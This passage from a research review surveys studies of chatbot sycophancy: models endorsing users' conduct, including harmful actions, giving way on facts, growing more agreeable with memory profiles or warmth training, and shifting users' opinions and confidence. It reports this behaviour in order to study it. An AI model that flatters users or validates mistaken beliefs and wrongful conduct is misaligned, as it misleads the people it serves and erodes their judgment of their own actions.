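A third set of prompts consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Models approved in 47% of their clear replies. This is the least informative of the three results, partly because there was no human comparison and partly because so few replies were clear. GPT-5's rate of 57%, for example, is based on only 8% of its replies. In one prompt, a user planned to make someone wait for a video call without saying how long or why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive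 and potentially hurtful, while GPT-5 called it a boundary and offered ways to word it.

Cheng and colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT to measure the less obvious ways chatbots protect a user's self-image. They used it to test eight models on the same kind of advice requests.

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or softens its advice | 87% | 20% |
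| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking, not changes to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the premise of the question | 90% | 60% |

The first two rows partly measure politeness, and a polite answer can still contain a correction. The last row is the most relevant to false beliefs. Humans challenged the premise in 40% of their replies and models in 10%, so a person is about four times as likely as a model to challenge a user who starts from a mistaken assumption, like the longboarder who wanted to lose a healthy fear.

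The people in these comparisons were mostly writers of highly rated Reddit comments, along with some professional columnists. They may be blunter than the friend or relative a user would otherwise have asked. If so, the tests overstate how much disagreement the user loses by asking a chatbot.

How often a model agrees with users on facts does not necessarily predict how often it endorses their conduct, so a single sycophancy score would hide differences between the two. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rates of social sycophancy of the eight models Cheng and colleagues tested, but they note that an earlier study of factual agreement found it to be the most sycophantic.

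### Outlook, memory and long context

Most of these tests start a new conversation with a model that knows nothing about the user. To find out what happens when the model does know something, Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of whatever they normally used. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics ranging from coursework to recipes.

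Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?". Forum users had judged the poster to be wrong in every case. The models answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile, which was a short summary of the student generated from that history with a separate prompt. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

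| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

These changes are also in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from siding with 30% of users who were wrong to siding with about 75%. As evidence that a user was right, its agreement went from a maximum likelihood ratio of 3.3 to one of 1.3, and the user could not have known this from the reply alone.

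Having more information about a user doesn't seem to fully explain why models become more sycophantic. The memory profile was much shorter than the history it summarised, yet it usually had a much larger effect. It also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. How accurately a model had guessed the student's personality made no significant difference. Even pasting in unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the effect seems to come from having a lot of text before the question. Companies build their memory features differently and don't publish how they work, so the effect in commercial chatbots could be larger or smaller.

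How closely a model matched a user's outlook did depend on how accurately it could infer the user's politics. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the history made no significant difference by itself. But when the model could infer a student's politics very accurately from the history, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing.

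That is a modest shift, and it came from ordinary student queries, few of which were about politics. GPT-4.1 Mini still described the views of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45%. The question was neutral and mentioned no opinion, so students had no obvious reason to suspect that the answer had anything to do with them. Conlon and Schwardmann think users decode slanted advice, but that would be harder here than when a chatbot praises a view the user has just stated.

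### Two cases in which training increased agreement

The best-known case of training that made a chatbot agree more is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. OpenAI blamed the problem partly on training with users' ratings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", The Decoder reports. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said that developers had deliberately trained chatbots to flatter users after people reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

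Withdrawing the update did not remove GPT-4o's underlying tendency to agree with users. The audit of 11 models tested a version from November 2024, months before the update, that already approved of users' actions in 91% of its clear replies. Users noticed the increase in April because it was sudden, but they had apparently grown used to the ordinary level or never noticed it.

In the second case, the training did not reward agreement. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors than the originals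 in all four areas, and their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The warm models made 7.4 points more errors than the originals on questions without a false belief, and 11 points more when users added one, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Only about four of those 11 points therefore reflect a greater tendency to agree. On questions without a false belief, the gap rose to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

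To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models, apart from one small one, did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

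Their explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn the two habits together from human text. This is plausible, but the rewriting instructions specified validating language as well as empathy and informality, and validation is close to agreement. A friendly style without validation might have reduced accuracy less. The study does show that a developer who is only trying to make a model more pleasant can also make it more likely to agree with users.

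### What makes a model agree less

If training can increase agreement, it should also be able to reduce it. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give estimates that followed from its own stated probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before training, on a question where the model started at 50%, its estimate would have moved to 49% when given a third person's opinion and to 76% when given the user's. After one version of the training, it would have moved to 66% for a third person's opinion and 69% for the user's.

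Sycophancy almost disappeared by the researchers' measure, mostly because the model learned to defer to the third person as well. Its answers still moved 19 points when a user stated an opinion. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question, the total effect of the user's opinion was larger after training than before. A developer who wants a model to stand by its evidence would need to track that total effect as well as the difference between the user's effect and the third person's.

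Training has also had limited success with agreement about conduct. Cheng and colleagues tried both instructions and further training against the kinds of social sycophancy that ELEPHANT measures, and found that some were not easy to reduce.

Users can affect how much a chatbot agrees with them by changing what they reveal. Every model that Atwell and colleagues tested moved further toward an opinion when the user introduced it with "I think" than when the user attributed it to someone else. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result. They also cite a study in which models agreed more when users gave their opinion in the first message than when they raised it after the model had answered. Ann would therefore do better to ask "What might it mean when a manager clears a desk?" than to say that she thinks her manager is leaving. If she has to mention the theory, she could attribute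 it to a colleague. Turning off memory would probably help with some models too.

Models can also correct factual errors when they review their replies in a new conversation. Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model the replies in which it had affirmed a falsehood, without the conversation history. Four of the seven models corrected all of their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four.

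None of this helps much when the user's account is one-sided. The park visitor could have asked in the third person, in a new conversation and with the chatbot's memory off, and the account would still have described a thorough search for a bin that should have been there. Someone who leaves out their opinion also withholds evidence that the model could have used. This matters little when the question is about rice production, but more when the user is the only person who knows the situation.

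### Whether the problem is shrinking

Chatbots probably agree with plain falsehoods less often than they used to. In Rodriguez and colleagues' test, five of the six newer models gave in less than an eighth as often as GPT-3.5 did, and all of those models are now at least a year old. The climate test suggests that persistent users can still get chatbots to agree with them.

Approval of users' conduct has not declined as clearly. In the audit, GPT-5 approved of the actions of people seeking advice in 91% of its clear replies, the same as GPT-4o, and it took a clear position more often. It approved of harmful actions slightly less often, in 57% of clear replies compared with 67% for GPT-4o. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 was the only model whose sycophancy did not rise with any kind of user background, but it still found no fault with the user in 41% of cases where the forum had.

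Other evidence also points away from a general improvement. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew, including sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found no upward trend since 2024 in how far models' first replies favoured the user's side. Both findings could be right, since a model has little opportunity to flatter or give way in its first reply to a question about splitting $3.

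For outlook, there is no trend to report because Jain and colleagues tested only two models, both from spring 2025. The newest model in either their study or the audit is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the chatbots people use a year later may behave differently. Chatbots may also behave differently in an app than in a test. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface (API), which lacks the app's memory features, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that the access route affects social sycophancy.

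## What an agreeing chatbot does to opinions and confidence

Several teams have tested whether a chatbot that agrees with its users changes their beliefs, by having people talk to one and then asking for their views. The results look inconsistent, largely because the studies used different comparisons. Some compared the agreeing chatbot with one that objected, some with a default model, and some with a conversation about something else or no conversation at all.

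### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. PsyPost describes four versions of the conversation. Some participants discussed gun control with the default model, some with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and some with one instructed to question it and open them up to other perspectives. The rest talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

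The conversation about pets serves as a control. People might give different answers the second time because they have had longer to think, or because chatting put them in a good mood. Those effects should also appear in the pets group, so any difference between that group and the others comes from how the chatbot handled the topic.

A single short conversation with a chatbot produced small changes in how extreme and how certain people's opinions were. According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot raised extremity, meaning how far a rating lies from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points compared with the control group, and the critical chatbot lowered it by 2.28 points. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who started at 80 would have ended near 83 after agreement and near 78 after criticism. If opponents moved equally far the other way, agreement would have pushed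 the two sides about five points further apart. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the agreeing chatbot and fell with the critical one.

The default model did not make people significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this to mean that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. Its effect may also have been too small to detect. With only about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change half as large as the agreeing chatbot's. On gun control, at least, it showed no clear sign of the stronger confirmation that Conlon and Schwardmann thought likely in politics.

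The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, the agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly against the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This may be because a chatbot that calls someone's political argument thoughtful also compliments the person who made it.

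In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. This time, Rathje and colleagues used versions of the agreeing and critical chatbots that supplied facts and versions that only validated or only disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who heard agreement ended up with more extreme views than people who heard criticism, but Iyer reports no difference between the two groups without the facts.

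Agreement alone therefore seems to have had little effect on political opinions, which is roughly how people should respond to agreement they would have received whatever they believed. The facts had more effect, perhaps because a true fact seems worth believing regardless of who selected it. This resembles the simulation in which a chatbot misled rational users using only real headlines. It also means that learning to ignore compliments only partly protects users.

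### Quarrels with other people

The main evidence on personal conflicts comes from the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and five colleagues ran with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum had judged that person to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants did not know the forum's verdict. They read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum, wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and rated how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

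In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng's team asked for conflicts resembling one of four examples, which were chosen to be fairly low-stakes and ambiguous enough that people might change their minds. The Decoder reproduces two of the conversations, both about leaving out a sibling. The agreeing chatbot endorsed the decision not to invite a sister and praised how the user had communicated it. The other chatbot said excluding a brother was unjustified and pressed the user to consider the brother's perspective.

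Cheng's team report the differences between the groups in both points and percentages, from which the approximate averages below are calculated. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | In the right, after criticism | In the right, after agreement | Willing to repair, after criticism | Willing to repair, after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style (804 people) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
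| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The messages participants wrote showed the same pattern. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply and in 50% after an approving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody was going to receive these messages.

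The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps partly because participants gave their ratings from the point of view of the person in the story. Some may have been predicting how such a person would feel after being praised. The live chats don't have this problem, yet agreement and criticism still left people about a sixth of the scale apart, compared with roughly a twentieth in the political experiments. A verdict on an ambiguous quarrel can shift much more than a view on gun control, which people have usually held for years and heard argued before.

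The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. As with the political facts, what a reply left out may have mattered as much as its praise. The two lines of evidence don't fit together perfectly, because agreement made more difference in a family argument, where a chatbot has no independent facts, than on gun control. Perhaps "was I in the right?" is partly a question about what other people would accept, so approval feels like an answer even without supporting facts. Nobody has tested this by separating approval from reasons in a personal conflict, as Rathje and colleagues did for politics.

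Cheng's team found little sign that the effects were confined to a susceptible group. The effects persisted after the team controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. In one of the experiments, the effect on participants' belief that they were in the right was stronger among those who viewed AI favourably.

### What a critical chatbot leaves open

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the comparison chatbot in these experiments had instructions to be critical of the user but polite, so it was not a neutral baseline. Participants gave ratings only after the conversation, so their starting views are unknown. In the live chats, people felt about one point more in the right after agreement than after criticism, but the results don't show whether agreement raised their ratings or criticism lowered them.

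Suppose we knew how the same people would have rated themselves without talking to any chatbot. The one-point gap is compatible with all of these answers:

| Rating without a chatbot | Effect of agreement | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | +1.0 | none |
| 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.2 | none | −1.0 |
| 5.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

In the top row, agreement causes all the harm and criticism has no effect. In the third, agreement is harmless, so the experiment measured the benefit of criticism. In the last, talking the quarrel through calms people a little, whatever the chatbot says. Many people probably feel more or less in the right when they start describing their own quarrel, which would make the lower rows more likely, but Cheng's team deliberately asked for ambiguous cases.

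The political experiments included the pets group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. If both of Iyer's figures are relative to that group, the gap between the agreeing and critical chatbots was 4.96 points, of which agreement caused 2.68 (54%) and criticism caused the rest. Without the pets group, an experiment on gun control would have reported an effect nearly twice as large as that of agreement alone. The difference for quarrels may not divide in the same proportion, but criticism probably contributed to it.

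Cheng's team acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval. The team's audit of 11 models also included replies that took no clear position. If users interpret many of those as approval too, chatbots seem to agree with people more often than the counts of explicit approval suggest. But the problem with neutral replies doesn't justify leaving out a control group that talks to nobody, or one that talks about pets.

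Whether the missing baseline matters depends on what the user would otherwise have done. If they would have asked a frank friend, criticism is the right comparison, and an agreeing chatbot deprives them of whatever correction the friend would have achieved, even if it leaves their opinion unchanged. If they would have brooded alone, they are harmed only by whatever the agreement itself does. Most of the human replies in the audit did not clearly object either, so few real advisers are as reliably critical as the comparison chatbot. The experiments on quarrels therefore probably exaggerate what a typical user loses, except in cases like the imagined dilemmas, where people on the forum had agreed that the person was wrong.

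### Whether people discount agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's optimistic account depends on users allowing for a chatbot's slant. In one of the imagined-dilemma experiments, Cheng's team told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the replies lower in quality, but agreement affected them just as much as it affected the others. They evidently had doubts about AI in general but did not correct for flattery.

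Agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, both on how right they felt and on their willingness to repair. This fits the idea that people treat approval as independent testimony and give it more weight when the source seems more objective. But Cheng's team measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it, so the causation could also run the other way. People who have just become convinced that they were right may conclude that whoever agreed with them was objective.

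People are not good at judging whether an adviser is objective. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated the agreeing and critical chatbots as equally objective. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, by contrast, participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the critical ones as highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. On average, participants still became less extreme after talking to the critical chatbots.

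*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment that recruited 2,800 people, tested whether labels reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence on how people see real disputes. Everyone talked for eight turns to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Above the chat, participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a statement of the harm it can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

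These results have two possible explanations. The more obvious one is that people cannot correct for flattery even when they are warned about it, because they still don't know how large the slant is or what the other person in the dispute would say. The other is that the agreeing chatbot never raised anyone's confidence, so the warning had nothing to undo. The experiment cannot rule out the second explanation because all four groups talked to an agreeing chatbot.

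Trust can also fall when a chatbot agrees too warmly. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied a chatbot's friendliness separately from whether it adapted its answers to the user's opinion. Adapting made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it, but it made a less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and raised their trust. Cheng's team found a partly similar pattern in the imagined dilemmas, where agreement raised people's belief in the adviser's integrity less if the reply was warm and human-like. However, warmth made no significant difference to how much people felt they were in the right. Trust is therefore a poor measure of influence, and a chatbot that people find slightly insincere may still shift their opinion.

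### Default models and relationship problems

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the agreeing chatbot to agree, so it may not resemble the chatbots people use. For quarrels, it seems fairly similar. Cheng's team checked that the chatbot in their live chats approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. That comparison excludes replies that took no clear position, so their chatbot may still have approved more often overall.

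*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. In the experiment, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular default model. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default model scored close to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement.

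Hall and Hart interpret the longer and deeper replies as a sign of greater mental effort, and they may well be right. But people who have just been contradicted also write more to defend themselves, and they can write a long, detailed defence without reconsidering anything. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. As Lee points out, the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered only one conversation on one kind of problem.

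On gun control, the default model had no clear effect on how extreme people's views were, but a model instructed to agree made them more extreme. On relationship problems, an instruction to validate users changed very little, apparently because the default model was already doing so. This fits the audits, in which models sided with users about their conduct far more readily than they accepted false statements. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Even so, the experiments on quarrels are probably a better guide to ordinary chatbots than the agreeing chatbot in the political experiments is.

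### The experiments by what they compared

The table groups the experiments by the comparison they made, starting with those that compared talking to a chatbot with having no relevant conversation. It includes two experiments from earlier in the debate, on economic decisions and on the number rule, because they used comparisons that the others lack.

| Compared with | Experiment | Outcome | Result |
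|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Conlon and Schwardmann, economic decisions | Gap between people with opposite leanings | Narrower with the default model, about the same with a more sycophantic one |
| Chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues, politics | Extremity and certainty | Agreeing chatbot raised both; default model had no significant effect on extremity; critical chatbot lowered both |
| Examples unrelated to the user's guess | Batista and Griffiths, number rule | Finding the rule | 5.9% with the default model, 29.5% with unrelated examples |
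| Default model | Hall and Hart, relationship problems | Liking, enjoyment and engagement | Validating chatbot about the same as the default |
| AI that objects | Hall and Hart, relationship problems | Liking and felt learning | More liking but less felt learning with the validating chatbot |
| AI that objects | Cheng's team, quarrels | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair | Agreement 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on the first, 0.5 to 1.5 points lower on the second |
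| AI that corrects errors | Bo and colleagues, finding faults in a program | Correcting misconceptions | Fewer corrected with the sycophantic chatbot |
| AI that does not adapt to the user | Sun and Wang | Trust | Lower if the chatbot was friendly, higher if it was not |

The effects are largest when studies compare an agreeing chatbot with an AI that objected or with impartial evidence. Compared with having no relevant conversation, only a chatbot instructed to agree clearly made people's opinions less moderate, and the effect was small. Researchers who report harm and those who report none are therefore often answering different questions. Cheng's team ask what people lose when a chatbot agrees instead of objecting, while Conlon and Schwardmann ask whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

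The choice of comparison doesn't fully explain why the results differ. An agreeing chatbot made political opinions more extreme than they were in the pets group, which is close to a no-chat control. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version, however, left choices about as far apart as they would have been without a chat. Almost a quarter of that version's arguments still went against the user, and people knew little about the tasks beforehand, so they learned something new even from slanted advice. Participants in the political experiments had probably already heard most of the arguments on both sides.

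No experiment in the table compares an agreeing chatbot with no chatbot on a personal quarrel. This is unfortunate because default models agree with users most about quarrels, and quarrels also produced the largest difference between people who used an agreeing chatbot and people who used a critical one.

### Opinion, confidence and accuracy

The extremity, certainty and accuracy of a person's opinions can change separately, and the experiments differ in which of these changes they can detect. Rathje and colleagues asked about position and certainty separately, and found that a chatbot's agreement made people both more extreme and more certain. The rating of how far someone feels in the right mixes the two. A participant who moves from 4 to 5 may have decided that they were less to blame, or may have become more certain of the opinion they already held.

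Some of the agreeing chatbots in the political experiments supplied facts, and relevant facts can justify a little more confidence, so not all of the participants' extra certainty was false confirmation. But participants saw these chatbots as unbiased, so they had no reason to ask what the chatbots had left out. Someone who knew that the chatbot was instructed to agree would have gained much less confidence from the same facts.

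Accuracy is harder to assess because there is no agreed correct level of support for gun control, but the self-ratings provide an indirect check. Rathje and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random, so those who talked to an agreeing chatbot should have been no more intelligent or empathetic, on average, than those who talked about pets. But they rated themselves more highly. Agreement therefore made people's view of themselves less accurate, unless the pets group was underrating itself, which people seldom do on such traits.

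Bo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of lost accuracy, since their students' misconceptions about machine learning were checkable errors. But the comparison chatbot had information about those misconceptions, so the experiment shows that a sycophantic tutor is worse than a well-informed one, without establishing whether it is worse than a textbook or no help at all.

In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict can stand in for a right answer. By that standard, people who read agreement ended up on the wrong side of the midpoint, and people who read criticism ended up on the right side. The real conflicts have no such verdict, because nobody asked the other person involved, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. But participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, and they finished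 a full point apart. At least one group must have misjudged its own conduct, possibly the one that heard criticism.

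## Whether people revise a belief when a chatbot disagrees

Experiments on conspiracy theories can show how far criticism from a chatbot changes people's minds. Participants rate a belief, talk to a chatbot that disputes it and then rate it again, while a control group talks to a chatbot about something else. The experiments on quarrels couldn't show this because participants gave no ratings beforehand.

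In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The researchers then gave the chatbot the participant's reasons and instructed it to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80% sure to about 64%, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants also became more doubtful of unrelated conspiracy theories.

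The chatbot persuaded people mostly with true statements. According to *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary by the science news service Scimex, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading, and none as false.

### Removing one feature at a time

These conversations differed from an ordinary correction because the chatbot was friendly, wrote at length and answered each person's own reasons, and because participants had read that it was neutral. To find out which of these differences mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults, removing one possible cause at a time. They used GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second.

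| Experiment | Version | What was different | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | Nothing | 10.9 |
| First | Inform only | The chatbot had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Short replies | The chatbot wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| First | Debate | Participants expected to debate the chatbot | 11.9 |
| First | Announced aim | Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
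| First | No facts | The chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Second | Single message | One tailored message replaced the conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Unrelated topic | Participants discussed pets, firefighters or medical care | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The no-facts chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions.

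The chatbot's warmth made little difference compared with the facts it supplied. Costello and Pennycook had a language model rate how much the chatbot tried to build rapport. The no-facts version scored about the same as the standard one but reduced belief only a third as much. The inform-only version reduced belief as much as the standard one despite scoring much lower on rapport. Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot's agreement with users also had little effect on their political opinions unless it supplied facts.

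The experiments could easily have missed smaller contributions to the effect. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so a friendly manner might have added two points undetected. Conversation may also add something, since the single message kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The no-facts instruction removed citations and logical arguments as well as facts, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered.

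Participants who reported more exposure to counterarguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else. It is also unclear why facts helped them, but perhaps they had heard general dismissals before and the chatbot was the first to address the particular evidence that had convinced them. The amount of evidence seems to matter less than its relevance, because the chatbot with short replies made a third fewer claims and was no less effective.

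These effects are large for a short conversation, but the average believer did not become a sceptic. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered average confidence from 80.5% to 65.9%, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. By Bayes' rule, someone who moved that far would have treated the whole conversation as evidence of about 2 to 1 against the theory, less weight than Ann gave to a cleared desk. Responses also varied widely. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. But among those who explained their final rating in the first experiment, about 45% had not lowered it.

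### Whether people discount an AI that objects

A chatbot instructed to argue against a belief will call it false whether or not it is. Its verdict is therefore no evidence about whether the belief is true, and only its facts and arguments can justify a change of mind. Most participants couldn't have known this, since they had read that the AI was neutral. When Costello and Pennycook told one group that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

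Perhaps these people had never given the verdict much weight and were judging the facts on their merits. The no-facts result supports this, because a supposedly neutral AI that called the theory false without giving reasons moved people only slightly more than a chat about pets or firefighters did. Or they may not have allowed for a persuader choosing its evidence. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations when the theory is false, because people would move towards the truth under either one. Testing a chatbot that argues against true beliefs, using only true but selected facts, would distinguish them.

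What people think they are talking to also seems to make little difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment in which belief fell whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI. Costello and Pennycook report that belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labels did not make messages less persuasive.

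Some people do discount a chatbot's arguments. Costello and Pennycook combined three experiments and found that belief fell by two more points for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Participants whose belief ratings did not fall often complained that the evidence was thin, but some called the chatbot biased. Even people with fairly low trust in AI lowered their belief by 10.7 points.

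The size of the change depends much more on the subject. The critical chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' first political experiment made participants' views less extreme by only about two points. A view on gun control depends partly on values that no fact can refute, while most conspiracy theories are claims about events. Facts still seem to help in politics. Costello and Pennycook cite a study of election campaigns in Canada and Poland in which chatbots were much less persuasive without factual claims. They also cite a study on British political issues in which the most effective instruction to the chatbot was to use a lot of evidence.

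If conspiracy believers lived in echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, they would already have a reason to dismiss an outsider's evidence. Costello and Pennycook therefore asked participants how many people close to them shared the belief. Even in the quarter of participants with the most such people, belief fell by about seven points more than in the control group. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has published work in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, although prejudice may help to sustain them. This evidence suggests that most of the believers tested were closer to being in a bubble than an echo chamber. But people who complete paid online surveys may be more willing to listen than the most committed believers, many of whom would never start the conversation.

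### When a chatbot takes back its own mistake

The conspiracy believers in these experiments had not talked to the chatbot before, whereas many users talk to theirs every day. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. Drew then stated a common health misconception, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from a chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

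The three corrections worked about equally well, though with 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it had corrected itself and at 4.8 when another source had corrected it. Several said they took the self-correction as a sign of honesty.

People who felt a stronger social bond with Drew also changed their belief more, but only if the correction came from Drew. Sen and Lee conclude that the bond makes a correction more effective. If so, the chatbots that users are fondest of would also be the best at correcting them. However, participants described the bond in a questionnaire at the end of the session, so those who found Drew's correction convincing may have liked Drew more as a result. That would also produce a link between bond and belief change only in the group Drew corrected.

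Drew was also withdrawing its own claim, which is easier to accept than being told that you are wrong. Few participants were probably very attached to what it had said about spinach a few minutes earlier. The closest equivalent for a mirroring chatbot would be to admit that it had agreed with the user too readily, and the experiment suggests that this need not reduce the user's trust in it.

### Users who did not ask for a challenge

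In the experiments on conspiracy theories and on Drew, the researchers had decided in advance what the chatbot should correct. Even in the inform-only version of the conspiracy experiment, the instructions identified the user's belief as a conspiracy theory and directed the chatbot to give the state of the evidence and address the user's claims in detail. A default model has no such instructions, so it has to detect the error and raise it, even when a user wants help writing a post about a cover-up and hasn't asked whether there was one.

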